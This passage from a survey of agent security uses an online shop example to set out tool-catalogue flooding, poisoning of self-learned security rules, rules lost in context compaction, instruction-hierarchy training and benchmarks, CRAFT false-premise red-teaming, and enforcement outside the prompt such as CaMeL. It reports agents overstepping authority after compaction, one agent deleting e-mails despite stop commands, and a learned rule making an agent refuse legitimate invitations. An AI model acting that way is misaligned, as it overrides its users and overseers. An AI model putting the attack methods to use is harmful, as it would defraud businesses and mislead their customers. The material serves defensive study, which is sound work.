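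Both attacks leave legitimate tools visible to the model, and a better model might choose one. *ToolFlood* (Jawad and Brunel, 2026) describes an attack that removes this option by adding many tools whose descriptions together cover the likely requests for a task, so that the attacker's tools fill every place in the top-k. In a catalogue of 11,759 tools, an average of 145 planted tools took all five places for 91% of requests. Agents based on GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini then chose a planted tool about 95% of the time.

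The small differences between models are expected, because no model can choose a tool it never receives. A model can still decline to use any tool. In a separate test with GPT-4o, planted tools filled all five places for 89.4% of requests, but the agent chose a planted tool for only 84.8%, so it must sometimes have used no tool.

Adding many tools achieves little if the attacker doesn't match them to the requests. When Jawad and Brunel added 200 unmatched tools to the large catalogue, those tools never filled all five places. Attacks are also less effective when the system retrieves more tools than the attacker planned for. An attack planned for five places filled them all for 82% of requests, but when the system retrieved ten tools, it filled every place for only 52%.

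ToolFlood only works if the catalogue is open and the attacker has a good idea of what users will ask. Jawad and Brunel covered ten tasks, gave the attacker 100 sample requests for each, and then tested the attack on 50 new ones. They consider the official MCP Registry and OpenAI's GPT Store realistic targets because publishing there requires little more than a free account or a cheap domain name. They did not consider company catalogues that vet each tool.

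The planted tools in these tests did nothing, but hiding a legitimate tool can be enough to stop an agent from following a rule. Suppose the shop's agent must send any refund above $100 to Finance through an approval tool. If planted tools keep that tool from being retrieved, the agent still has the rule but can't follow the procedure. It may then refuse a refund the customer is owed, or look for another way to pay it.

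### A security rulebook that becomes too strict

Retrieved rules can also protect an agent. Le and colleagues designed Self-Evolving Defense, which writes security policies from experience and adds the three most relevant ones to the system prompt. After each task, a second call to a language model checks whether the agent did something harmful. If it did, the system records the failure and writes a general rule against it. The system then merges the new rule with similar ones or places it under a broader rule.

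On AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection against agents with tools, 49% of injected instructions succeeded against DeepSeek V4 Flash without a defence, 3.7% succeeded with the best rival defence, and 0.42% succeeded with Self-Evolving Defense. The agent completed as many ordinary tasks with Self-Evolving Defense as it did without a defence.

This result may depend on information that a real deployment would lack. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (Noor and Jiang, 2026) reports that the released code for the AgentDojo test selects what to learn from using the benchmark's own record of which attacks succeeded. Noor and Jiang used the system's judge instead, as a deployer would have to.

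They then turned the learning process against the agent's users. They hid an instruction in a message on Slack, a workplace chat service, telling the agent to add an outsider to a private channel. The agent, based on a Nemotron model with 30 billion parameters, followed the instruction. The judge correctly classified this as harmful, and the system wrote a rule to prevent it. But the rule covered membership changes in general, not just those requested by outsiders, so the agent began refusing its own users' requests to invite colleagues.

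The agent completed all 50 legitimate membership requests in ten runs without this episode, but only 18 of 50 in ten runs with it, and each of those ten runs included at least one wrongful refusal. The agent still completed every unrelated task, and the original injection failed in all 60 attempts. One episode was enough to cause the full effect. After further ordinary use, the agent's success rate recovered to only 60–65%.

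The size of the effect is uncertain. The success rate was 36% in the first batch of runs and 52% in a second batch of ten, although every run in both batches was affected. The attack also requires an agent that follows the first injection. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b did, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 did not, so with those three models the defence had no harmful episode to learn from.

Noor and Jiang also made five attempts to corrupt the rulebook more directly. They tried to:

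- get the attacker's instruction copied into a rule;
- add enough other entries to displace a useful rule;
- make the system merge several rules into an unsafe one;
- fool the judge with forged records of success;
- split a harmful act into steps that looked harmless.

All five attempts failed. The displacement attempt failed because the useful rule was still more relevant to the request than the added entries were. *ToolFlood* similarly found that tools not matched to the expected requests displaced almost nothing. An attacker who can write entries directly can match them closely to those requests, but here the defence writes every entry, so the attacker has much less control over the wording.

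A test that counts only successful injections would have missed the damage, because no injection succeeded but the defence made the agent much less useful. The equivalent at the online shop would be one fraudulent refund that leads the agent to refuse refunds in general, which a competitor might want.

A system can learn rules that block legitimate acts even without an attacker. Noor and Jiang found that the judge sometimes misclassified legitimate acts, such as adding an internal colleague to a channel, as harmful, and the system then learned to forbid them. Le and colleagues had warned that over-restrictive rules could accumulate. In one of their tests, rules learned from harmful tasks raised the share of legitimate tasks the agent refused from 0% to 5.1%.

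Noor and Jiang tried two remedies. The first, an idea from the earlier system Membrane, shows the rule-writing model a legitimate request alongside the harmful one. The second generates eight legitimate requests for each new rule and narrows the rule if it would block them. On Nemotron, the first remedy raised the success rate from 52% to 82%, and the second raised it to 88%. On gpt-oss-120b, the first raised it from 44% to 72%, and the second to 60%, so neither remedy was consistently better. Injections still never succeeded. Some wrongful refusals persisted even when the rule correctly exempted requests from users, because the agent applied the rule too broadly.

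### Rules that disappear without an attack

A growing store can displace a rule by accident. If the shop's staff upload 50 legitimate documents about coffee machines, some may outscore the refund limit, as the planted note did. Rules that have reached the context can also disappear from it when a long conversation exceeds the length the model can accept.

Software usually deals with this by compaction, which replaces the earlier conversation with a summary. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) describes the usual trigger. If H is the conversation so far, ℓ(H) its length in tokens and L the model's limit, compaction starts when

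ℓ(H) ≥ αL

for some fraction α. With a limit of 200,000 tokens and α = 0.8, it starts at 160,000. The agent then continues from the summary, so a rule that the summary leaves out no longer affects its output.

Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta AI, described such a case in 2026. Yue had told an OpenClaw agent to suggest which e-mails to delete and to wait for approval before acting. This worked on a small test inbox, but the real one was large enough to trigger compaction, which "lost my original instruction", according to Yue's post, reproduced on Simon Willison's weblog. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records that the agent tried to delete e-mails despite repeated commands to stop. The compaction explanation is Yue's own, and the loss of the original instruction does not account for the agent ignoring the later ones.

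*The Missing Boundary* (2026) found that such failures come from what the summary omits rather than from the shortening itself. Agents had an opportunity to exceed their authority while carrying out a legitimate task. They never did so with the full conversation or after compaction that kept the limits on their authority. When compaction left those limits out, they exceeded their authority in 87% of cases.

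Repeated compaction makes constraints more likely to be omitted. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) reports that 91% of constraints survived one round, 62% survived two and 46% survived three. The model then broke the lost constraints without any sign of uncertainty in its output.

Summaries also tend to omit instructions that are hard to recover. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that, in records of real coding sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what not to do six times as often as descriptions of what to build. The agent can often recover those descriptions by rereading its files, but a prohibition that a user typed into the chat may exist nowhere else.

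*Governance Decay* (2026) describes a "Compaction-Eviction Attack", in which the attacker influences the summary so that it omits a legitimate constraint. This has the same effect as pushing the constraint out of the top-k, but it happens at a later stage, so protecting the search does not prevent it.

In *CompAct-Bench* (2026), the software compacts the context by copying the system prompt and the task instruction word for word and summarising only the rest. Compaction done this way can't remove or alter a rule in the system prompt. If the agent has to retrieve the rule through a search, the search can miss it, and even if the search finds it, a later summary can leave it out.

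### Screening what the search returns

Solanki and colleagues propose a defence called CLD-KB, which inspects each retrieved rule before the model receives it. It has two detectors and blocks a rule if either one flags it. One learns what the embeddings of the 60 genuine rules look like and flags anything too different. The other checks whether a rule fits one of the three categories. If d_c is the cosine distance from a rule to the nearest genuine rule in category c, its spread is

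max d_c − min d_c

over the three categories. A genuine rule is close to its own category and further from the others, so its spread is large, above 0.20 for all 60 rules. The planted rules used vocabulary from all three categories, and their spread was below 0.15. With the threshold at 0.17, CLD-KB caught all 24 planted rules and wrongly flagged none of the genuine ones.

This is weak evidence because the researchers tested CLD-KB only on the attack they had built it around and set the threshold after seeing the gap between the two groups. An attacker could avoid a small spread by writing in the style of a single category. Solanki and colleagues expect the other detector to catch such a rule, but leave testing this to future work.

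The other detector may catch it, but if the published settings are right, it would also flag almost any other rule outside the original 60, including one that the commander had just approved. The detector measures the similarity of two rules as exp(−0.1 × D²), where D is the distance between their standardised embeddings. With 768 standardised coordinates, D² for two typical rules is about 1,500, so their similarity is practically zero even if both are genuine. CLD-KB permanently deletes any rule that the detector flags.

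A list of hashes of the approved rules would catch the same planted rules more simply, and staff could add a hash whenever they approved a new rule. The software should check the list before it ranks the entries, so that unapproved entries can't displace approved ones.

*TrustRAG* (2025) describes a defence for collections too large to approve entry by entry. According to Solanki and colleagues' summary, it groups the retrieved texts by similarity to find suspicious clusters, then has the model compare the remaining texts with its own knowledge. In tests on Llama 3.1 8B, TrustRAG cut attack success rates from between 49% and 99% to at most 7%. But a single planted text forms no cluster, and the model has no knowledge of its own about one shop's refund limit, so the defence suits general facts much better than private rules.

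### Outvoting a planted text

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) presents RobustRAG, a defense that guarantees a limit on the damage a few planted passages can do, however persuasive they are. It divides the retrieved passages into groups, has the model answer from each group alone, and combines the answers, a strategy called isolate-then-aggregate. A planted passage can therefore affect only the answer from its own group.

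A majority vote shows what the guarantee requires. Suppose that each passage forms its own group and that, without an attack, a of the k passages lead to the right answer and the rest to no answer. An attacker who gets m passages into the top-k displaces at most m of the good ones. At least a − m votes for the right answer remain, against at most m for the false one, so the right answer wins whenever

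m < a/2

If seven of ten passages correctly name the world's highest mountain, the system can tolerate three planted passages. Models can word the same answer differently, so RobustRAG combines answers more flexibly, but it also relies on good passages outnumbering bad ones.

Rules rarely meet this condition. The shop's refund limit is in one entry, so a = 1, and the vote cannot guarantee protection against even one planted passage. If the limit doesn't reach the top-k, the vote cannot recover the correct answer. The shop could repeat the limit in many entries, but the copies would take up places that other rules need, and staff would have to update them all together.

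### Controlling the store and fixing the critical rules

Access control addresses retrieval poisoning more directly. The shop can keep its policies in a collection that only the policy team can edit, and put manuals, tickets and other outside material in another. If the software searches each collection separately and reserves some places in the results for policies, a supplier's note can't displace the refund limit, however high the note scores. A member of the policy team, or someone with that person's password, could still displace it.

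Restricting who can read stored texts does not restrict who can write them. For example, preventing customers from reading a refund policy does not prevent anyone from adding to it. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) lists controls on where stored texts come from and authorisation for retrieved knowledge as separate layers of defence. The authorisation system it cites protects confidentiality.

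Open tool catalogues can't restrict publishing in the same way, but they can limit how many of the top-k tools come from one publisher. Jawad and Brunel compared six defences against 100 planted tools, using GPT-4o. A filter for injected instructions made no difference because the descriptions contained none, and removing near-duplicates barely helped. Allowing at most two tools per publisher worked best. The planted tools no longer filled the whole top-k for any request, and the agent chose a planted tool 41.4% of the time instead of 84.8%. But all the planted tools came from a single account. An attacker with three accounts could fill five places again, so the limit is useful only if accounts are hard to obtain.

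The most reliable protection against displacement is to include critical rules in every context instead of retrieving them. Software can put the refund limit in the system prompt or in a fixed block that compaction doesn't change, so its inclusion doesn't depend on a similarity score. Critical tools, such as the one for requesting approval, can be included the same way.

Including every rule in the prompt often adds little text. The examples that Solanki and colleagues give from their rulebook are 8 to 14 words long. If all sixty rules are about that long, they total less than 900 words, so the system could have included the whole rulebook every time. By comparison, one system prompt in *CompAct-Bench* is about 30,000 characters long. But in *τ-Knowledge*, the bank's agents did no better with all 698 documents in the prompt. A deployer with a long rulebook has to decide which rules are critical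 enough to always include. Limits and prohibitions are the best candidates, because an agent may search for a procedure it lacks but has no reason to look for a missing prohibition.

Always including a rule ensures that the model receives it, but the model may instead follow a false rule that an attacker has added to the context.

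## Training models to rank instructions by their source

Providers train a model on an instruction hierarchy so that it follows the online shop's genuine refund limit instead of an attacker's competing rule. The hierarchy usually ranks the system prompt above the user's messages, and the user's messages above tool results.

### Building the conflicts

Wallace and colleagues proposed this training in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) and tried it on GPT-3.5. Most user requests are compatible with the system prompt, so the model has to learn to disobey a lower-ranked source only when it conflicts with a higher-ranked one. Suppose the shop's system prompt limits replies to 100 words. The model should grant a customer's request for a reply in French, which fits that rule, but keep to 100 words if the customer asks for 500.

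The two cases need different training examples. For requests that fit, Wallace and colleagues started from a single request with several parts, such as answering a complaint in French in under 100 words, together with a good answer. They spread the parts over different levels of the hierarchy and trained the model to give the same answer as before. For conflicts, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction. If s is the system prompt, u the user's request and e an instruction planted in a tool result, the targets are:

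- when u fits s: the answer to s and u written as one request;
- when e conflicts with s or u: the answer to s and u alone.

A model trained to ignore every lower-ranked instruction would resist injections, but it would also refuse harmless requests, such as one to write in French. Researchers call this over-refusal, and the training examples of compatible requests are meant to prevent it.

The target for conflicts omits e, so the model may learn to leave planted text out of its answer as well as disobey it, even when the user needs that text as content. This may partly explain why SecAlign, which trains on similar targets, often omitted planted content in Hermon and colleagues' tests.

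More recent work often uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training favours those that score well. The scoring must be reliable, so researchers create conflicting instructions for which a program can check the model's answers. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) takes tasks with checkable constraints, puts the constraints in the system prompt and rewrites some of the users' requests to contradict them. During training, the system prompt also tells the model to reason about how the user's request relates to the system prompt before it answers.

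*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) uses short Python programs to produce the training answers, so it doesn't need a model to write them. It pairs two text-processing instructions, such as capitalising a passage and reversing its word order, and runs a program for each. One output becomes the preferred answer and the other becomes the rejected one.

In *IH-Challenge* (2026), Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5 mini on conflicting instructions, including attacks that an opponent generated during training, and rewarded it when its answer satisfied the highest-ranked constraint. The model then resisted more attacks of kinds it had not trained on, including fake system messages and attempts by human testers. On a test in which a system prompt forbids a tutor to give away answers, its score rose from 0.96 to 0.99. The training also did not make it over-cautious,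 since its score on a test of needless refusals improved from 0.79 to 1.00. But the human attacks were a fixed collection and the automated attacker did not adapt to the model, so these gains may not hold against someone who revises each attempt.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic rank sources

OpenAI's 2025 specification has six levels of authority. The examples from the shop are illustrations.

| Level | Where the instruction comes from | Example |
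|---|---|---|
| Root | Rules in the specification that nobody can override | No help with building weapons |
| System | OpenAI, in the specification or a system message | Stricter rules for younger users |
| Developer | The company that builds the application | The $100 refund limit |
| User | The person using it | A request for a reply in French |
| Guideline | Defaults that context alone can override | No swearing |
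| No authority | Tool results, quoted text, the model's own earlier messages | A supplier's manual |

The model should collect every instruction that might apply and give each the authority of its source. It should then discard any that conflict with an instruction that has more authority, any that a later message at the same level replaces, and any that look like mistakes. A request can conflict with an instruction's purpose as well as its wording. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks a recipe app's assistant for sports news. The developer's prompt doesn't mention sport, but the model should still steer the user back to cooking.

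Users can loosen some rules but not others. In OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, a model should generally write a humorous insult when a user asks for one, despite a default policy against abuse, but no user can change the rule against helping with a bomb.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the October 2026 edition with the previous one and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged. The new edition moves the instruction to control side effects, such as deleting files or spending money, from the root level to the user level, where a user can explicitly override it. It also adds a rule against getting around a prohibition by delegating the forbidden act.

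The new edition also explains how memories and earlier conversations should inform the model's understanding of what people want, according to Newsroom America. A planted memory could therefore do harm even if it has no authority as an instruction. If a planted note in the shop agent's memory records that the owner prefers generous refunds, the model may treat it as evidence of the owner's wishes. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says models need judgment in situations their instructions don't address, and such evidence matters most in those situations.

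The specification describes how OpenAI intends its models to behave. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), the company acknowledges that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" it.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, names three parties whose instructions count: Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude, and users. Claude should usually trust them in that order, though users keep some protections that operators cannot remove. Claude should treat instructions in documents, search results and tool outputs as information. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character with OpenAI's rules of action. The two companies largely agree on prompt injection, since neither gives an outsider's text any authority of its own.

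### How well models keep to the ranking

*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts between instructions. In some, the user asks for something the system prompt forbids. In others, a tool result contains an instruction the user never gave. A model passes if it follows the higher-ranked requirement. The table gives pass rates for some of the models.

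| Model | System prompt against user | User against tool result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 95.6% | 93.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.3% | 90.6% |
| GLM 5 | 86.3% | 71.9% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% | 33.7% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6% | 69.6% |

The best of these models followed the ranking almost every time, and the leading companies have since released stronger ones. But a deployer can't assume that a model that follows the system prompt over users will also rank tool results correctly. Grok 4.20 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 when users contradicted the system prompt, but it followed the tool result in well over a third of the conflicts that involved one.

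Scores also depended on the kind of rule. On average, models complied 53% of the time when the system prompt forbade all tool calls, 90% when it forbade one particular tool, and 92% when it limited a tool's arguments. The last result is encouraging for the shop, whose refund limit restricts an argument of the payment tool.

Instructions planted in tool results were better at changing models' answers than at causing forbidden actions. Models resisted about 80% of attempts to extract information, half of attempts to change the format or language of their answers, and 45% of instructions to misreport what the tool had returned. A security test that counts only stolen data and unauthorised payments would miss an agent that misinforms its user.

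McCauley and colleagues work for HiddenLayer, a security company that has an interest in showing that models are vulnerable. But their tests may be too easy, because they fixed the planted instructions in advance, each conflict involved only one message from the user, and a model could often pass by refusing to act. A general inability to do the tasks explains little of the failure, since models passed 97 to 98% of the control tests, which contained no conflict.

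Some models don't give the system prompt priority over the user. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models and found that some favoured the system prompt, some favoured the user, and for others the source of an instruction made no difference. Llama 3.1 8B usually followed the user. Its internal activations indicated which instruction it would follow, and adjusting them raised its compliance with the system prompt from 13% to 53%. The researchers did this for only four conflicts, all about formatting or wording, so the technique may not work for rules such as a refund limit.

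Language may be another source of variation. *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) presents a benchmark that puts the competing instructions in any of six languages, and compares each model's performance with and without the conflict. Most of the training methods above do not appear to have covered such cases, and *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* used only English examples.

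### Marking and separating outside text

A model can rank a text correctly only if it can tell where the text came from. Spotlighting, a method that Microsoft researchers introduced in 2024, makes the source more obvious without any training. The software alters outside text before adding it to the context, and the system prompt explains the change and tells the model not to follow instructions in the altered text. The simplest version puts markers around the text. A stronger version marks the text throughout by replacing every space with an unusual symbol. A third encodes the text, which the model must then decode.

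Spotlighting works only if the software can identify which text came from outside and the model follows the explanation of how that text is marked. An attacker who learns the markers around the text may be able to imitate them, so the software should choose new ones each time. Marks placed throughout the text are harder to escape but use more tokens, and encoding the text is suitable only for models that can decode it reliably.

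McCauley and colleagues tested a related measure, warning the model in the system prompt that tool results are untrusted. Average resistance rose from 63% with no warning to 69% with a brief one and 76% with a detailed one. Grok 4.20 improved from 31% to 89%, whereas Qwen 3 235B stayed at about 5%. A warning is easy to add, but it is itself an instruction in the prompt, so it works only on a model that already tends to follow such instructions.

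StruQ trains the model to respect the separation. It works in three steps:

1. The developer's software puts instructions and data in separate sections, using reserved markers.
2. A filter removes those markers from the data, so that an outsider cannot forge a new section.
3. The model trains on examples with and without planted instructions in the data section, and the correct answer always follows only the genuine instruction.

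SecAlign also uses planted instructions, but gives the model two answers to compare. The preferred answer, y⁺, carries out the genuine instruction, and the rejected answer, y⁻, carries out the planted one. For a context c, training minimises

−log σ(β[log(p(y⁺ | c) / p₀(y⁺ | c)) − log(p(y⁻ | c) / p₀(y⁻ | c))])

Here p is the model during training and p₀ is a fixed copy from before training. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly training responds to the difference between the answers. The quantity shrinks as the model becomes more likely than p₀ to give the good answer and less likely than p₀ to give the bad one. StruQ only trains the model to give the good answer, whereas SecAlign also trains it not to give the bad one.

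Meta SecAlign applies this method to two of Meta's Llama 3 models and adds a separate message role for untrusted data. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends preference training to five levels of authority and bases the penalty on how serious a violation is. Letting a tool result override the provider's safety rules therefore brings a larger penalty than letting a user override a formatting rule.

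All these training methods require access to the model's weights, so customers of a closed model have to rely on its provider to apply them. StruQ and SecAlign also assume that the model should never follow instructions in the data section. That suits a program that summarises reviews, but not a coding agent whose user wants it to carry out the installation steps in a README.

Both methods can also fail when the model has to rely on the planted text to make a choice. Shi and colleagues' ToolHijacker attack on tool catalogues got a model trained with StruQ to choose the malicious tool 99.7% of the time. The model has to read the descriptions of the tools to choose between them, so it cannot disregard the attacker's description.

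### Screening inputs with a classifier

A classifier is a separate model that estimates whether a text contains an attack before the main model receives it. A deployer can add one to any model and update it as new attacks appear. The classifier requires extra computation, delays each response and raises some false alarms.

Even an accurate classifier can raise more false alarms than real ones. Suppose the shop's agent reads 10,000 outside texts a day, ten of them hostile. A classifier that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of honest texts would block nine attacks and about 100 honest texts, so roughly 92% of its alarms would be false. The shop could require stronger evidence before blocking a text, but it would then miss more attacks.

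Classifiers also depend on hostile text looking different from honest text. Shi and colleagues tested one type that measures how improbable the wording is, which exposes attacks made of gibberish. When set to flag fewer than 1% of honest tool descriptions, it missed 86% of the malicious ones that a language model had written in ordinary prose. EchoLeak's e-mail got past Microsoft's classifier in a similar way.

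### When the rule is present but argued away

A customer who cannot change or hide a rule may try to talk the agent out of applying it. OpenAI's 2025 specification covers some of these attempts by stating that lower-ranked text should not influence how the model interprets a higher-ranked rule, whether that text is a command, a moral appeal or a clever argument.

But a customer can also accept the rule and lie about the facts. If refunds above $100 need approval, the customer can claim to have it. That claim does not conflict with the rule, so ranking the two by source does not show whether the claim is true.

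*Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of deception with CRAFT, a system that uses several language models to play a dishonest customer. The first finds the parts of the company's policy relevant to the customer's request. A second invents a false premise under which the policy would allow the request, and a third lists facts the customer should avoid mentioning. The last talks to the agent and returns to the premise if the agent refuses.

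The agents worked for a simulated airline in 20 tasks adapted from τ-bench. In each task, the customer wanted something the policy forbade, and an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the forbidden action. With GPT-4o as both agent and attacker, CRAFT succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 50% for emotional pressure, 42.5% for a simulated user who made the same requests without a strategy, and 35% for a well-known general-purpose jailbreak. CRAFT's success rate fell to 47% without the model that devised the false premise, but only to 67.5% without the model that listed facts to conceal.

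Nakash and colleagues then tried three defences. In hierarchical prompting, they put the policy between tags and told the agent that the policy outranked everything else. In the other two, they reminded the agent of the policy before each response, using the full text in one and only the relevant passages in the other. The table shows attack success rates averaged over five agents.

| Defence | Ordinary user, one try | CRAFT, one try | CRAFT, at least once in four tries |
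|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 68% | 85% |
| Hierarchical prompting | 50% | 64% | 84% |
| Full policy reminder | 42% | 57% | 79% |
| Relevant policy reminder | 34% | 51% | 76% |

Telling the agents about the ranking barely helped. Reminding them of the relevant rules helped more, but mainly with the two OpenAI models. The reminders cut CRAFT's success rate against GPT-4o from 70% to 36%, but slightly raised it against DeepSeek-V3. Nakash and colleagues write that even with their best defence, attacks succeed more than 80% of the time when given four tries, but their figures for the individual agents average 76%.

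Hierarchical prompting only describes a ranking to the model, so its failure doesn't show that training a model on one would fail. But without a defence, CRAFT succeeded 71% of the time against GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI introduced in 2024 as its first model trained with the instruction hierarchy. It succeeded about as often against GPT-4o. Similar rates would be expected if the attack works through false facts instead of competing instructions.

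In a second set of tasks, for an online retailer, the agent had to verify the customer's secret token with a tool before taking any sensitive action. CRAFT succeeded only 2.5% of the time against GPT-4o, but 32% of the time against Qwen 2.5. The comparison with the airline is rough because the tasks differed, but it suggests that it is harder to persuade an agent to break a rule when the rule requires a specific check than when the agent has to judge a customer's story.

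All the agents date from 2024 or early 2025, and today's models would probably resist more of these attacks. The attacker also had the complete policy, which many companies keep private. But CRAFT did not learn from its failed attempts, whereas a real fraudster could.

### What a ranking is worth

Hierarchy training protects against text from low-ranked sources if the model has received the genuine rule and the software has labelled each source correctly. It doesn't help when an intruder has edited the system prompt or when the refund limit never reached the context.

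The better a model learns to rank instructions by source, the more serious it is to label a source wrongly. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that a trained model gives more weight to any text that software labels as privileged, which makes correct labelling a security requirement. Ordinary training data have the same effect even without deliberate hierarchy training, because models in records of past conversations almost always obey the system prompt. When the coding programs' summaries attributed a stranger's approval to the user, they gave that approval the user's rank before the model could compare sources.

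OpenAI's rule about later messages could make such an error worse. Suppose the shop's software loads a planted memory as a new developer message. The memory then replaces the $100 limit, because it has the same authority and arrived later.

Even when the labels are correct, training a model on role markers makes it likely, but not certain, to obey the right source. The training can still be worthwhile if it makes attacks succeed much less often. If 200 customers a month try to talk the shop's agent into a $900 refund, cutting their success rate from 50% to 2% reduces the shop's monthly losses from $90,000 to $3,600. Few businesses would reject that reduction because some fraud remained, just as spam filters are useful even though they miss some spam.

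The reply is less convincing when attackers can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An attack that succeeds 2% of the time has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in fifty independent attempts. Real attempts are not fully independent. With relevant reminders, CRAFT succeeded on average 51% of the time on one try, which would imply about 94% over four independent tries. The observed figure was 76%, because some agents kept refusing the same request. An attacker who adapts to each refusal could do better than one who only repeats the request, and adaptive attacks have broken many published defences.

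The value of a lower success rate therefore depends on how many attempts the deployer allows and how much harm one success does. The shop can limit repeated claims from the same customer and absorb four wrongful refunds a month. It could not accept the same risk with its customers' addresses, because one successful attack would disclose them all.

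## Enforcing rules outside the prompt

External enforcement does not depend on the model resisting an attack. An agent can move money, send mail or delete files only through tool calls. Each call has a fixed form, with a tool's name and a few values, such as an order number and an amount, so software can check it without interpreting prose.

### Three ideas from the 1970s

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) traces current systems of this kind to older work on computer security. A reference monitor, an idea from 1972, checks every access to a protected resource against a policy. It has to run every time, resist tampering and be small enough for people to verify. Nobody can verify a language model this way, so a model that enforces its own rules is not a reference monitor.

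Least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975, means giving each program only the permissions its job requires. The online shop's support agent needs to look up orders and issue small refunds, but not to export the customer list, edit the refund policy or record approvals from Finance. A login alone does not set these limits. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take there.

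Biba's integrity model, from 1977, prevents untrustworthy data from steering important actions. Every text and every program has an integrity level, I. When an agent reads a text, its own level falls to that of the text if the text's level is lower:

I(agent) ← min(I(agent), I(text))

The software then permits an action that requires level r only if I(agent) ≥ r. An agent that has read a stranger's e-mail can no longer make a payment, whether or not the e-mail contained an attack, so this protection doesn't depend on detecting attacks.

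This rule would make the shop's agent useless if applied directly, because the agent reads a customer's complaint before every refund. Much of the recent research is on ways to keep the protection while letting agents do more of their work.

### A refund limit that the model cannot change

The shop can put its refund limit in the payment service. Let x be the refund that the agent requests on an order, r the amount the shop has already refunded on that order, and a the total that Finance has approved for it, which is zero without an approval. The payment service pays only if

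r + x ≤ max(100, a)

A request for $900 without approval fails this test. Splitting it into nine requests for $100 fails too, because the second one would bring the total to $200. A check on only the size of each payment would allow all nine.

None of the four ways to defeat a rule in the prompt affects this calculation. The payment service will still refuse if an intruder raises the limit in the system prompt, plants a laxer policy, keeps the list of approvers out of the search results or forges a message from management. A false story about an approval, like those that fooled the airline agents in Nakash and colleagues' tests, also fails because the payment service looks up the approval in Finance's records. The agent must not be able to write to those records, or a customer could persuade it to add an approval.

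A customer may still talk the agent into a $100 refund they don't deserve, but the limit caps the loss. If 200 customers a month try to get $900 and half succeed, the limit reduces the shop's monthly losses from $90,000 to $10,000. If training has cut their success rate to 2%, the limit reduces the losses from $3,600 to $400. The rule should stay in the prompt too, because without it the agent will promise refunds that the payment service then rejects.

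A fixed limit works here because the same rule applies to every customer. Other decisions depend on who made the request. For example, the software should send an invoice to an outside address if an employee requested it, but not if the instruction came from hidden text in an e-mail. The tool call looks the same in both cases, so the software has to track where the request and the address came from.

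### CaMeL: a plan that outsiders cannot change

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, introduced in 2025, tracks these origins. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works. The system combines an interpreter, which is ordinary software, with two language models, an arrangement the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. Suppose an employee asks the agent to find the account manager's address in a supplier's latest e-mail and send last month's invoice there.

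1. The planning model reads the employee's request and nothing from outside. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that fetches the e-mail, extracts the address, fetches the invoice and sends it.
2. The interpreter runs the program and calls the tools.
3. To extract the address, the interpreter passes the e-mail to a quarantined model, which cannot call tools. This model returns an address, and the interpreter stores it in a variable. The planning model never receives the e-mail.
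4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with the people who may read it. The address carries the label of the e-mail it came from.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written as a Python function examines the tool, the values and their labels, and allows or denies the call.

A hidden instruction in the e-mail to send out the customer list has no effect, because the program has no such step. But an attacker can still influence the contents of a variable. The quarantined model might return the attacker's address as the account manager's, and the program would then send the invoice to the attacker. To prevent this, a policy can use the labels to block sending an invoice to an address taken from an outsider's e-mail unless the employee confirms it.

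These checks are finer-grained than a sandbox, which restricts what a program can reach on a computer. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that a sandbox allowing e-mail cannot stop an agent from sending out a secret in a plausible message.

Narisetty and colleagues report that, with OpenAI's o3, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks under attack on the AgentDojo benchmark, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. CaMeL used almost three times as many tokens. Injections of the kind CaMeL is designed to stop never succeeded. CaMeL's developers also showed that data can leak indirectly, for example when an attacker triggers an error and learns something from the program stopping.

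CaMeL checks each call just before it runs, so it has no natural way to express a rule about a whole task. It may also discover that an approval is missing only after hours of costly work. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, checks the plan before calling any tool. It converts the program into a finite set of states and the possible steps between them, and a model checker, a tool for verifying such systems, searches for a path that breaks a rule. The shop might use two rules:

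- Always (refund above $100 ⇒ approval already obtained)
- Always (ticket opened ⇒ Eventually (ticket closed))

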